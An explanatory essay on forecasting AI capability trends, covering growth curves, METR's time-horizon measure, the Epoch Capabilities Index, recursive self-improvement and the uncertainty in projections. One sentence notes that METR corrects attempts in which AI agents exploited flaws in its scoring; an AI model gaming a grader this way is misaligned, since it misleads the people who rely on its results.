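# Extrapolating AI capability trends and reasoning about sudden acceleration

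## What a capability trend is, and what counts as acceleration

A capability trend is a series of measurements of AI models' performance, plotted against the models' release dates. Forecasters extrapolate the trend by fitting a line or curve to the series and extending it to future dates. The best-known precedent is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, saw that the density of components on computer chips was doubling at a steady pace and predicted that this would continue. The prediction held for more than 50 years, according to The Indian Express. The AI series cover far less time. The main index in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, starts in March 2022.

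People who work with these series disagree about how far ahead to trust a trend and what to infer when one steepens. On the first question, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from test results already overstate the length of research task that AI completes in practice inside AI companies, and that the gap is widening. On the second, a point above the line may be a fluke, the result of one unusually large training run, or an early sign that AI is speeding up its own development. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought the first two explanations more likely for a strong model from April 2026, but could not rule out any of the three.

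By December 2026 the strongest models were settling mathematical questions that specialists had thought about for years, according to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They also help build their successors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's AI agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, with people still central to the work. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the developer Anthropic was improving its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the pace of progress determines how quickly the risks grow.

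### How developers make a model and test it

A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. Developers build one in stages. In pretraining, they feed a neural network an enormous body of text and other data, and adjust the strengths of its internal connections until it predicts that data well. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Much of the next stage, post-training, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developers' software rewards outputs that succeed and penalises those that fail. The method suits mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Developers can also use extra computation each time someone uses the model. A reasoning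 model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which lets it solve harder problems.

These stages can improve at different rates. Until about 2024, most gains came from larger pretraining runs. Since then, a growing share has come from post-training and from computation when the model is used. A trend line through the models' scores combines the gains from all these stages.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, used to compare different models. It can distinguish models only within a limited range of ability. Two models that fail every task both score zero, even if one is slightly better, and two excellent models may both score 98% while differing a good deal in ability. A benchmark is saturated when models solve so much of it that their scores no longer distinguish them. Tracking a long trend therefore requires a scale that outlasts any single benchmark.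 Two such scales recur in the debate. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks.

### Four shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so its doubling time stays constant. Logistic growth begins almost exactly like exponential growth, then slows as it nears a ceiling, so its plot is S-shaped. In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. In the table, each shape starts at 1 and reaches about 2 after a year. In the last column, the yearly multiplier starts at 2 and rises by a tenth each year.

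| Year | Linear | Exponential | Logistic (ceiling of 50) | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 7.0 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 12.3 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 19.8 | 83 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 28.3 | 267 |

In year 2 the exponential and logistic columns differ by about 5%, which is less than the error in most measurements of AI ability. By year 6 the exponential value is more than double the logistic one. An observer with only the first three rows could not tell that a ceiling exists, let alone where it is.

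Hyperbolic growth is an extreme case of the last column. Suppose the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit inside 24 months, and the formula gives no finite value beyond that date. No real quantity becomes infinite, so even a hyperbolic curve that fits past data well must fail before that date.

Exponential growth does not look fast when it starts, as Yates (2021) points out in *The dangers of allowing exponential growth*, so the everyday use of "exponential" to mean "fast" is a mistake. British laboratories sequenced two cases of the delta variant of covid-19 on 20 March 2021 and 18 a week later. By 1 May the figure was 735, or 12% of all sequenced cases, and it was too late to stop the spread.

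Exponential series cover a wide range, so analysts usually plot them on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios and the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 32 to 64. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's time horizons as 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On an ordinary chart 12 centimetres tall, GPT-4 would sit less than a millimetre above the bottom. On a logarithmic chart, the gaps between successive models are 3 doublings, then about 3.3, 2.2 and 2, so all five points are easy to compare.

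Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. A quantity that starts at y₀ and doubles every D months has the value y = y₀ × 2^(t/D) after t months. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives log y = log y₀ + t/D, a straight line in t with slope 1/D, so a shorter doubling time makes a steeper line. According to The Indian Express, the time horizon's doubling time fell from about seven months to three or four, which roughly doubles the slope. On the same axis, logistic growth bends downward and faster-than-exponential growth bends upward.

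Forecasters use "acceleration" to mean progress that rises faster than a straight line on a scale where steady past progress was straight. This is narrower than the ordinary sense, in which exponential growth accelerates because each year adds more than the last. For the time horizon, the scale is logarithmic. ECI scores can be used unconverted because they have already risen along roughly straight lines. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon but not of the ECI, then fits eight candidate curves to each series, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola. On any one measure, several of the upward-bending curves predicted later results well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

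### Three things that "acceleration" can mean

A level jump is a one-off gain, after which progress continues at the old rate. The cause is usually something that can happen only once. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gives an example. For a while, developers could expand reinforcement learning very quickly because they had spent so little on it compared with pretraining. If the speed-up ends when the two reach similar scale, its only effect is to bring the long-run trend forward by less than a year. Todd makes the same point about a company that raises its training compute by an unusually large amount at once. The company gets future capabilities early but cannot repeat the increase.

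A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of progress. It can coincide with a jump. When Epoch AI compared reasoning models with earlier ones, it found both a one-off gain in performance and a trend two to three times as steep. After the slope steepens, the doubling time stays constant at its new, lower value.

Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI's help with AI research makes each doubling of capability faster than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) state the condition exactly in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computation to train a model to a given level. Let Ȧ be the amount research adds to A per unit of time, so the growth rate is Ȧ/A. Suppose A is 10% higher, with the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power held fixed. Better algorithms make better models,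 which help find the next improvement and so raise Ȧ, but the easiest ideas have already been found, which lowers it. If Ȧ ends up only 6% higher, the growth rate falls by nearly 4% and growth keeps slowing. If Ȧ is also 10% higher, the growth rate stays the same and growth is exponential. If Ȧ is 14% higher, the growth rate rises, and the next round of improvement starts from a faster pace.

Their formula adds up the channels through which this happens:

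ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

Here C is the capability of the models, and each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The term ε(Ȧ,A) measures the direct effect of past ideas on the search for new ones, and the product measures their indirect effect through better models, which help with that search.

Because this definition holds the other inputs fixed, a trend that bends upward because a company bought far more chips does not qualify, however steep it gets. Full automation of research does not necessarily qualify either. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that growth becomes explosive only if the feedback loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

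The condition can also hold for a while and then lapse, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. For example, if training needs two processes that each use 50 units of computation, and AI can improve only one of them, a tenfold reduction in that one cuts the total from 100 to 55. Further progress on it can't bring the total below 50. On a chart, a spurt that stalls like this would eventually look like a level jump.

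In public debate, people often use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) instead. METR (2026) notes that some writers apply it to any feedback from AI into AI development, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or for development without humans. Two people can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether RSI has begun.

### Why the first few points cannot tell them apart

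The columns show an imaginary index on which steady progress is a straight line and a new model is released every three months. On the old trend, each release adds 2 points. In the level-jump column, one release adds 3 points more than usual, and then the old rate resumes. In the slope-change column, every release adds 4 points. In the last column, the first release adds 3.6 points and each later release adds a fifth more than the one before.

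| Release | Old trend | Level jump | Slope change | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 102 | 105 | 104 | 104 |
| 2 | 104 | 107 | 108 | 108 |
| 3 | 106 | 109 | 112 | 113 |
| 4 | 108 | 111 | 116 | 119 |
| 5 | 110 | 113 | 120 | 127 |
| 6 | 112 | 115 | 124 | 136 |

If each score has an error of 2 points either way, an observer can tell after two releases that something has changed, but not what. The observer can clearly distinguish the jump from the other two columns at the fourth release, a year in, but can't tell a slope change from self-sustaining acceleration until the fifth. The forecasts differ widely well before the data can distinguish the three cases. Suppose an important ability arrives at 130 points. The old trend reaches that score at the fifteenth release, and a level jump reaches it at the fourteenth. A slope change reaches it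 at the eighth release, and self-sustaining acceleration at the sixth, eighteen months from the start.

Something close to this happened in April 2026, when Anthropic published test results for a model named Claude Mythos Preview. The model scored well above the company's earlier trend on its in-house version of the ECI. Anthropic fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and found that the later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where the break was placed. *Over eight months of progress in two* explains that the highest figure comes from putting the break at Claude Opus 4.6, the model immediately before Mythos. The later line then runs through only two points, so a jump looks the same as a change of slope. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the faster trend would continue.

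Days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. A commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two* quoted Anthropic's measurements, which put the new model about 1 point above the old trend line, within the normal scatter, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos. This suggested that Mythos was a one-off, but only weakly, because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos and so did not move the frontier. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on models that Anthropic had not released. The commentator Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still be read as a single step at Mythos with no change of rate, but he thinks that reading fails once the internal models are added. The estimated slope is then about 1.9 times the old one.

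## Choosing a measure of AI capability

A forecaster has to choose a measure of capability before extending a trend. MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to genetics, shows how quickly a single benchmark can saturate. Lee reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. A straight line through the first two scores passes 100% in 2024. The actual scores flattened because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and it is hard to get much above 93% without cheating. Researchers then wrote a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. Nobody knows how to convert scores on one test into scores on the other, so the two series can't be combined into one trend.

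METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's ECI both place easy and hard tasks on a single scale. METR ranks tasks by how long they take people, while Epoch AI infers difficulty from AI models' results.

### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which expresses AI capabilities in human terms. To calculate it, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt its tasks while being timed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people finish in 40 and 90 minutes, the length is √(40 × 90) = 60 minutes. Where METR has no usable times, a researcher or other expert estimates the length.

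An AI agent, meaning a model connected to software that lets it use tools and act over many steps, then attempts each task about six times. A program marks each attempt as a pass or fail. METR's staff also look for attempts in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring, and correct those marks.

Next, METR fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) sets out the formula in *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*. It is equivalent to this one, where p is the agent's chance of completing a task of length t:

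p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%, and β controls how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR's software finds the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. The chance of success, plotted against the logarithm of task length, forms a falling S-shaped curve called a logistic curve. Logistic growth has the same shape, but is plotted against time instead of task length.

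Suppose an agent makes six attempts at each of 25 tasks, with five tasks at each of five lengths. That gives 30 attempts per length.

| Task length | Passes out of 30 | Observed rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 23 | 77% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 22 | 73% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 15 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 8 | 27% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 7 | 23% | 20% |

The best fit has h = 60 minutes and β = 1, so the 50% time horizon is one hour. At the 80% horizon, p = 0.8, so (t/h)^β = 1/4 and t = 15 minutes.

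A smaller β makes the curve shallower and widens the gap between the two horizons. With β at 0.6, the same agent would have an 80% horizon of only 6 minutes. METR's two horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 differ by about the same factor, with 12 hours at 50% and a little over one hour at 80%.

The shape of the fitted curve can also make a model's time horizon fall when its results improve. METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's actual failures on a few easy tasks had made the fit shallower, so the curve dropped below 50% at a longer task length.

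People often misread time horizons. A two-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds on about half of tasks that take people two hours. The agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would, and its chance of success varies among tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

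### What Time Horizon 1.1 changed

In January 2026 METR replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Long tasks matter most for strong models because they show where those models begin to fail. With more of them, the upper end of the error range for Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

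METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Among tasks that had both an estimate and measured times, METR found that about 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length.

The new suite also changed the trend, although most of the models were the same. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because older models' horizons fell and newer ones' rose, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. Over two years, a 165-day doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 21, compared with about 48 for a 131-day doubling time. For the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest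 models.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI rests on item response theory, a set of statistical methods that estimate how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is from the same table of right and wrong answers. A standard version gives the chance that a model solves a question as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher than difficulty, the chance is 73% when a is 1 and 95% when a is 3.

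The analyst uses software to estimate C, D and a by finding the values that best fit all the results at once. Two models can be placed on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as a chain of shared benchmarks connects them. For example, an old model and a mid-level model might both have scores on an easy benchmark, while the mid-level model and a new model both have scores on a hard one.

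The results do not determine where zero lies or how big a point is, so the analyst has to choose both by convention. Doubling every C and D and halving every a leaves all the predicted chances the same, as does adding 100 to every C and D. The spacing between models also depends on the formula. In this one, each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of solving a given question by the same factor, e^a, however able the model already is. A differently shaped curve would change the spacing and could bend a trend that was straight.

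A claim that progress has sped up can be expressed as the ratio between two slopes on one index. That ratio doesn't depend on the size of a point, so "twice as fast as before" stays true if the units change, though not necessarily if the formula changes. Anthropic has an in-house version of the ECI, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* calls AECI. A gain of five points on AECI may not equal a gain of five points on the ECI, but a ratio such as METR's 1.9-fold speed-up needs no conversion.

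METR's curve belongs to the same family of methods and uses the logarithm of human time as its measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that choice on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They let difficulty rise with task length in any pattern instead of assuming a straight line. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Outside that range, the relationship was close to a straight line. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 fell largely within the flat range, so it probably overstates how much the models improved.

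Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. They see a trade-off between time horizons and Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI can pool many benchmarks because it does not tie ability to anything outside the tests, but a point on its index is harder to interpret than an hour of work.

### When the tasks run out

When a model passes most of METR's longest tasks, its estimated time horizon can still rise, unlike a saturated MMLU score, but the error range becomes very wide because METR needs tasks the model fails in order to set an upper limit. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved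 the estimate, then about 14 and a half hours, to 8 or 20.

METR estimated the time horizon of the next record-holder, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. When it added the model to its chart in May 2026, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. In early September, its page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as models without a published horizon.

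The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, since none in the suite takes more than about 30 hours, but Lee points out that this would be expensive. METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and the tester would have to be an experienced programmer with four free working weeks.

METR has therefore broadened what it measures. With Epoch AI it built MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents can complete some of these projects that would take people weeks, but that they are significantly weaker on challenges that need strategic judgment. In November METR published a new assessment of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title adds that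 those capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The assessment includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Other test suites have run into the same limit. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to saturating the suite even though it had to answer without first reasoning in writing. Its estimated time horizon was roughly 15 to 40 minutes, which is not comparable with METR's figures because those come from agents that can reason at length and use tools.

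### Objections to the time horizon, and METR's replies

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are unrealistic. A program must be able to score each one, which rules out much work that calls for judgment. The agents do not interact with other agents, few tasks penalize a single mistake, and the setting rarely changes unless the agent changes it. METR rated its tasks for "messiness", the features that make real work harder than a test. In the original results, no model passed more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks there is a strong case for making this the main result.

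METR accepts most of the criticism. It says on its own page that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could do a professional's normal eight-hour day. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original paper, lists further limits in METR (2026). He notes that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, while those for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. METR defends the trend by pointing to the growth rate, which has looked similar across the fields it has studied even where the horizons differ in length. On this evidence, the 12-hour figure does not describe work in general, but the objection weakens the trend less.

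Witkin also suspects that models have memorised some answers. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's suite, have public solutions. METR checked for memorisation by dropping every public task from Time Horizon 1.1. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to about 7. The drop came mainly from removing a handful of optimisation tasks, at which Opus 4.6 is especially strong. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the trend as a whole, though the check shows again how much the newest estimates depend on a few tasks.

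The human times also have problems. METR recruited its testers mainly through its employees' professional networks, and its original time horizons relied on 286 successful attempts at 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. Witkin argues that this group is too small and skewed to represent software engineers in general. He adds that METR paid by the hour, so slower testers earned more, though it also offered bonuses for finishing quickly.

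METR replies that the testers were skilled, with about five years of relevant experience on average. It agrees that their times are probably too long, because they came to each task without the background an employee would have. It suggests reading a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. Kwa argues that consistency matters more than choosing the perfect tester. If every task length is double what it should be, every horizon is doubled too, and the line on a logarithmic chart moves up without getting steeper.

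Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they change the slope. Kwa replies that task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or roughly 13 doublings. If the error rises from nothing on the shortest tasks to a factor of two on the longest, it adds only one doubling to those 13. This defends the long-run trend well but gives little support to claims about the past year or two. Kwa also relays a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longest tasks lack measured times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* found a related weakness in the original suite, which had only 14 tasks in the range that frontier models' horizons moved through during 2025, from about one hour to about four.

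An hour of human work would not be a natural unit of capability even if tasks were timed perfectly. Kwa says that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work that people can hand over, since the failures that remain may each take longer to fix. He also can't explain why OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs, where price should roughly track the hours involved. METR defends the unit on practical grounds, because people understand hours and the scale is long enough to reveal a growth rate. When METR fitted curves to the results from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential matched them much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

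### Whether passing a test means doing the job

METR also ran the clearest test of whether automated scores reflect useful work. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software that automatically runs tests on each fix a model proposes. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four active maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written fixes. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. The reviewers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

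Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR scaled the AI results to count that rate as a perfect score. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the automated tests. On average, the maintainers scored the models 24 percentage points lower than the automated grader did. They rejected fixes that were badly written, ignored the project's conventions, broke other parts of the code, or failed to solve the original problem.

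For extrapolation, it matters more whether the gap between the automated scores and the maintainers' scores is growing. The automated scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster, but METR considers this weak evidence. Among only the models that were the best available on release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

METR does not think the study shows a fixed limit on what AI can do. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise after comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The result is still evidence against reading a 60% score as meaning that AI can handle 60% of real requests.

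OpenAI estimates from records of its own research that its agents' success rate on tasks needing four to eight hours of human work rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. For two-to-four-hour tasks the October figure was 46%, which would put the 50% horizon below four hours. Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours on METR's suite in February. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it supports Naam's view that test results overstate the length of real work that AI can handle. The low success rates don't imply slow progress, since the rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. The type of work also made a large difference. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

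### What makes a measure worth extrapolating

A good measure of AI capability covers a long range, because an error of one doubling matters much less in a series of 13 doublings than in a series of two. METR's time horizon runs from tasks of a few seconds to tasks of many hours, which is why its long-run growth rate is more trustworthy than its figure for any single model.

The set of tasks behind the measure should also stay stable. If the tasks change, the analyst should test old models on the new set before comparing them with newer models. METR could do this for only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier series, partly because some were no longer available. An index like the ECI needs a similar check, since refitting it with new benchmarks can change existing scores as well as add new ones.

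A measure should have headroom, meaning that the best current model still fails a good share of the tasks. This is easy to check before making a forecast. Time Horizon 1.1 lost its headroom within months of its release. The ECI is cheaper to extend because Epoch AI can add a hard benchmark without paying people to spend weeks on each task. With pretraining loss, there is no risk of running out of tasks, but a lower loss does not show which jobs a model can do.

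The last requirement, and the hardest to combine with a long range, is a link to something people care about, such as research completed or code that a maintainer would accept. OpenAI's success rates on real research tasks are the most closely linked of any measure here, but they cover only March to October 2026. The time horizon goes back to 2019 but is less closely linked. Until the records of real work cover a longer period, a forecaster can take the growth rate from the time horizon up to early 2026, use the ECI for models that the time horizon can't measure, and use results from real work to judge how much the test scores overstate what AI can do.

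## Projecting a trend one to five years ahead

To project a trend, a forecaster chooses which past data to use, fits a line, extends it, puts a range around the result, and states in advance what later measurement would count against it. The time horizon makes a good worked example because the arithmetic is short. With H₀ as today's horizon and d as the doubling time in months, the formula for exponential growth gives the horizon after t months:

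H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Let H₀ be 5 hours, roughly METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The table projects H₀ forward using doubling times of seven months and four months.

| Years ahead | 7-month doubling | 4-month doubling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 hours | 40 hours | 2.4 |
| 2 | 54 hours | 320 hours | 5.9 |
| 3 | 177 hours | 2,560 hours | 14 |
| 4 | 580 hours | 20,500 hours | 35 |
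| 5 | 1,900 hours | 164,000 hours | 86 |

A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours. By November 2030 the seven-month line reaches tasks that take one person about a year, and the four-month line reaches tasks that take about 80 years. The two lines differ by a factor of 2.4 after one year, which hardly matters for next year's plans, but the gap grows by the same factor every year and is about 80-fold by the fifth.

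### Choosing the window and the range

Estimates of the doubling time differ mostly because they use different data windows. In METR's January 2026 results, the doubling time is 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. At those rates, a 5-hour time horizon would grow to 18, 34 or 86 hours after one year.

A long window averages out the noise in individual models, but if the pace has changed, it also mixes in an old rate that no longer applies. Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, estimated that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper. With a seven-month doubling time, they would have grown only 2.4-fold. This favours the shorter windows, although properly testing for a changed slope takes more than one comparison.

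The range of a projection should reflect the uncertainty in the slope. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. After one year, this gives a projected time horizon of 24 to 53 hours. After five years, the top of the range is about 53 times the bottom. These ranges are still too narrow because they treat the starting figure as exact and assume that growth stays exponential.

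The forecaster also needs a failure condition that somebody can check. For the seven-month line, it would be reasonable to call the line too slow if METR's whole 95% interval for a new model lies above it, and too fast if the intervals for all the records set over the following year lie below it.

### Checking the first year

METR estimated horizons for three more leading models in the months after Opus 4.5. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the first two, with figures reproduced from METR's data file as of October 2026.

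| Model | Months after Opus 4.5 | 7-month line | 4-month line | METR's estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 5.5 hours | 5.9 hours | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.7 hours | 8.4 hours | 12 hours (5.3 to 60.6) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5 | 8.2 hours | 11.9 hours | at least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |

The four-month line passes through all three intervals. The seven-month line passes through two and falls just below the third, so it fails the condition, but only because of one model. The intervals are so wide that a line with a two-month doubling time would also have passed through all of them.

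The two projections for November 2026 were 16 and 40 hours, but METR's tasks are unreliable above 16 hours, so the comparison could not go much further. METR's November assessment, which found some capabilities still growing exponentially, also tested judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The projection is therefore about tasks with checkable answers, and a forecaster who applies it to research as a whole is making a further assumption.

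OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks provide a rough check of the trend on real work. Drawing METR's success curve through the rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks gives a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes in March 2026 and a little over two hours in October. The horizon doubled about every five months, which is between the two rates in the example, but it started from a much lower level than either line.

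In the same calculation, the 80% horizon grows by only about a third in seven months. The exact figure is unreliable because the calculation rests on two points per month and extends the curve well below two hours. But the slow growth agrees with Naam's finding that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than in extrapolations of METR's chart. Someone who needs reliable work from AI should project the 80% horizon separately rather than assume it keeps pace with the 50% horizon.

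### Noise in the measurements

An error in the starting figure multiplies every later value by the same amount. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, or about one doubling either way. With a four-month doubling time, that moves the date of any milestone by about four months, however distant. This uncertainty matters more than the choice between a four-month and a seven-month doubling time in a one-year projection, but hardly matters by comparison in a five-year one.

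In March 2026, after a mistake was found in its software, METR examined how much its estimates depend on choices in the analysis. The software had penalised steep success curves, which made all the fitted curves slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Task selection was the largest source of uncertainty, often moving a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. METR's published intervals already include this. The shape of the success curve mattered less. METR tried eleven alternatives, including curves that allow for occasional failures on very easy tasks and methods that assume no particular shape. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR also tested how well each version predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve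 with the same steepness for every model predicted best, which suggests that estimating each model's steepness separately adds more noise than information.

METR was least sure about errors in the task lengths. The tasks with the longest estimates tend to be overestimated, which makes the strongest models' horizons too long. METR added extra noise to the lengths in simulations, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizons without noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes, though METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. As a cruder check, METR capped every task's length at eight hours, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

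Almost every alternative lowered the recent 50% horizons, though most results stayed inside the published intervals. Correcting for noise in the task lengths lowers the horizons of the newest models but barely changes those of models before Opus 4.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and a year later Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours. The doubling time between those two points is 3.3 months, or 4.1 months with the corrected figure for Opus 4.6. Measured from GPT-4, which came out almost three years before Opus 4.6, the doubling time rises only from 4.7 months to 5.1 with the same correction. A shorter window shows a change of pace sooner, but errors in the newest points affect it more.

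### Error in the slope

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a separate reanalysis, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons and the doubling time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which is reassuring about the slope, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas most of METR's corrections lowered them. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

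ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger testers. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for easy ones, and the trend would look flatter than it is.

Even a 10% error in the doubling time produces a large error in a long projection. If the doubling time is between 3.6 and 4.4 months instead of exactly 4, the one-year projection ranges from 33 to 50 hours, and the five-year projection ranges from 64,000 to 520,000 hours. At five years, the forecaster can say little more than that the number will be very large if the trend holds.

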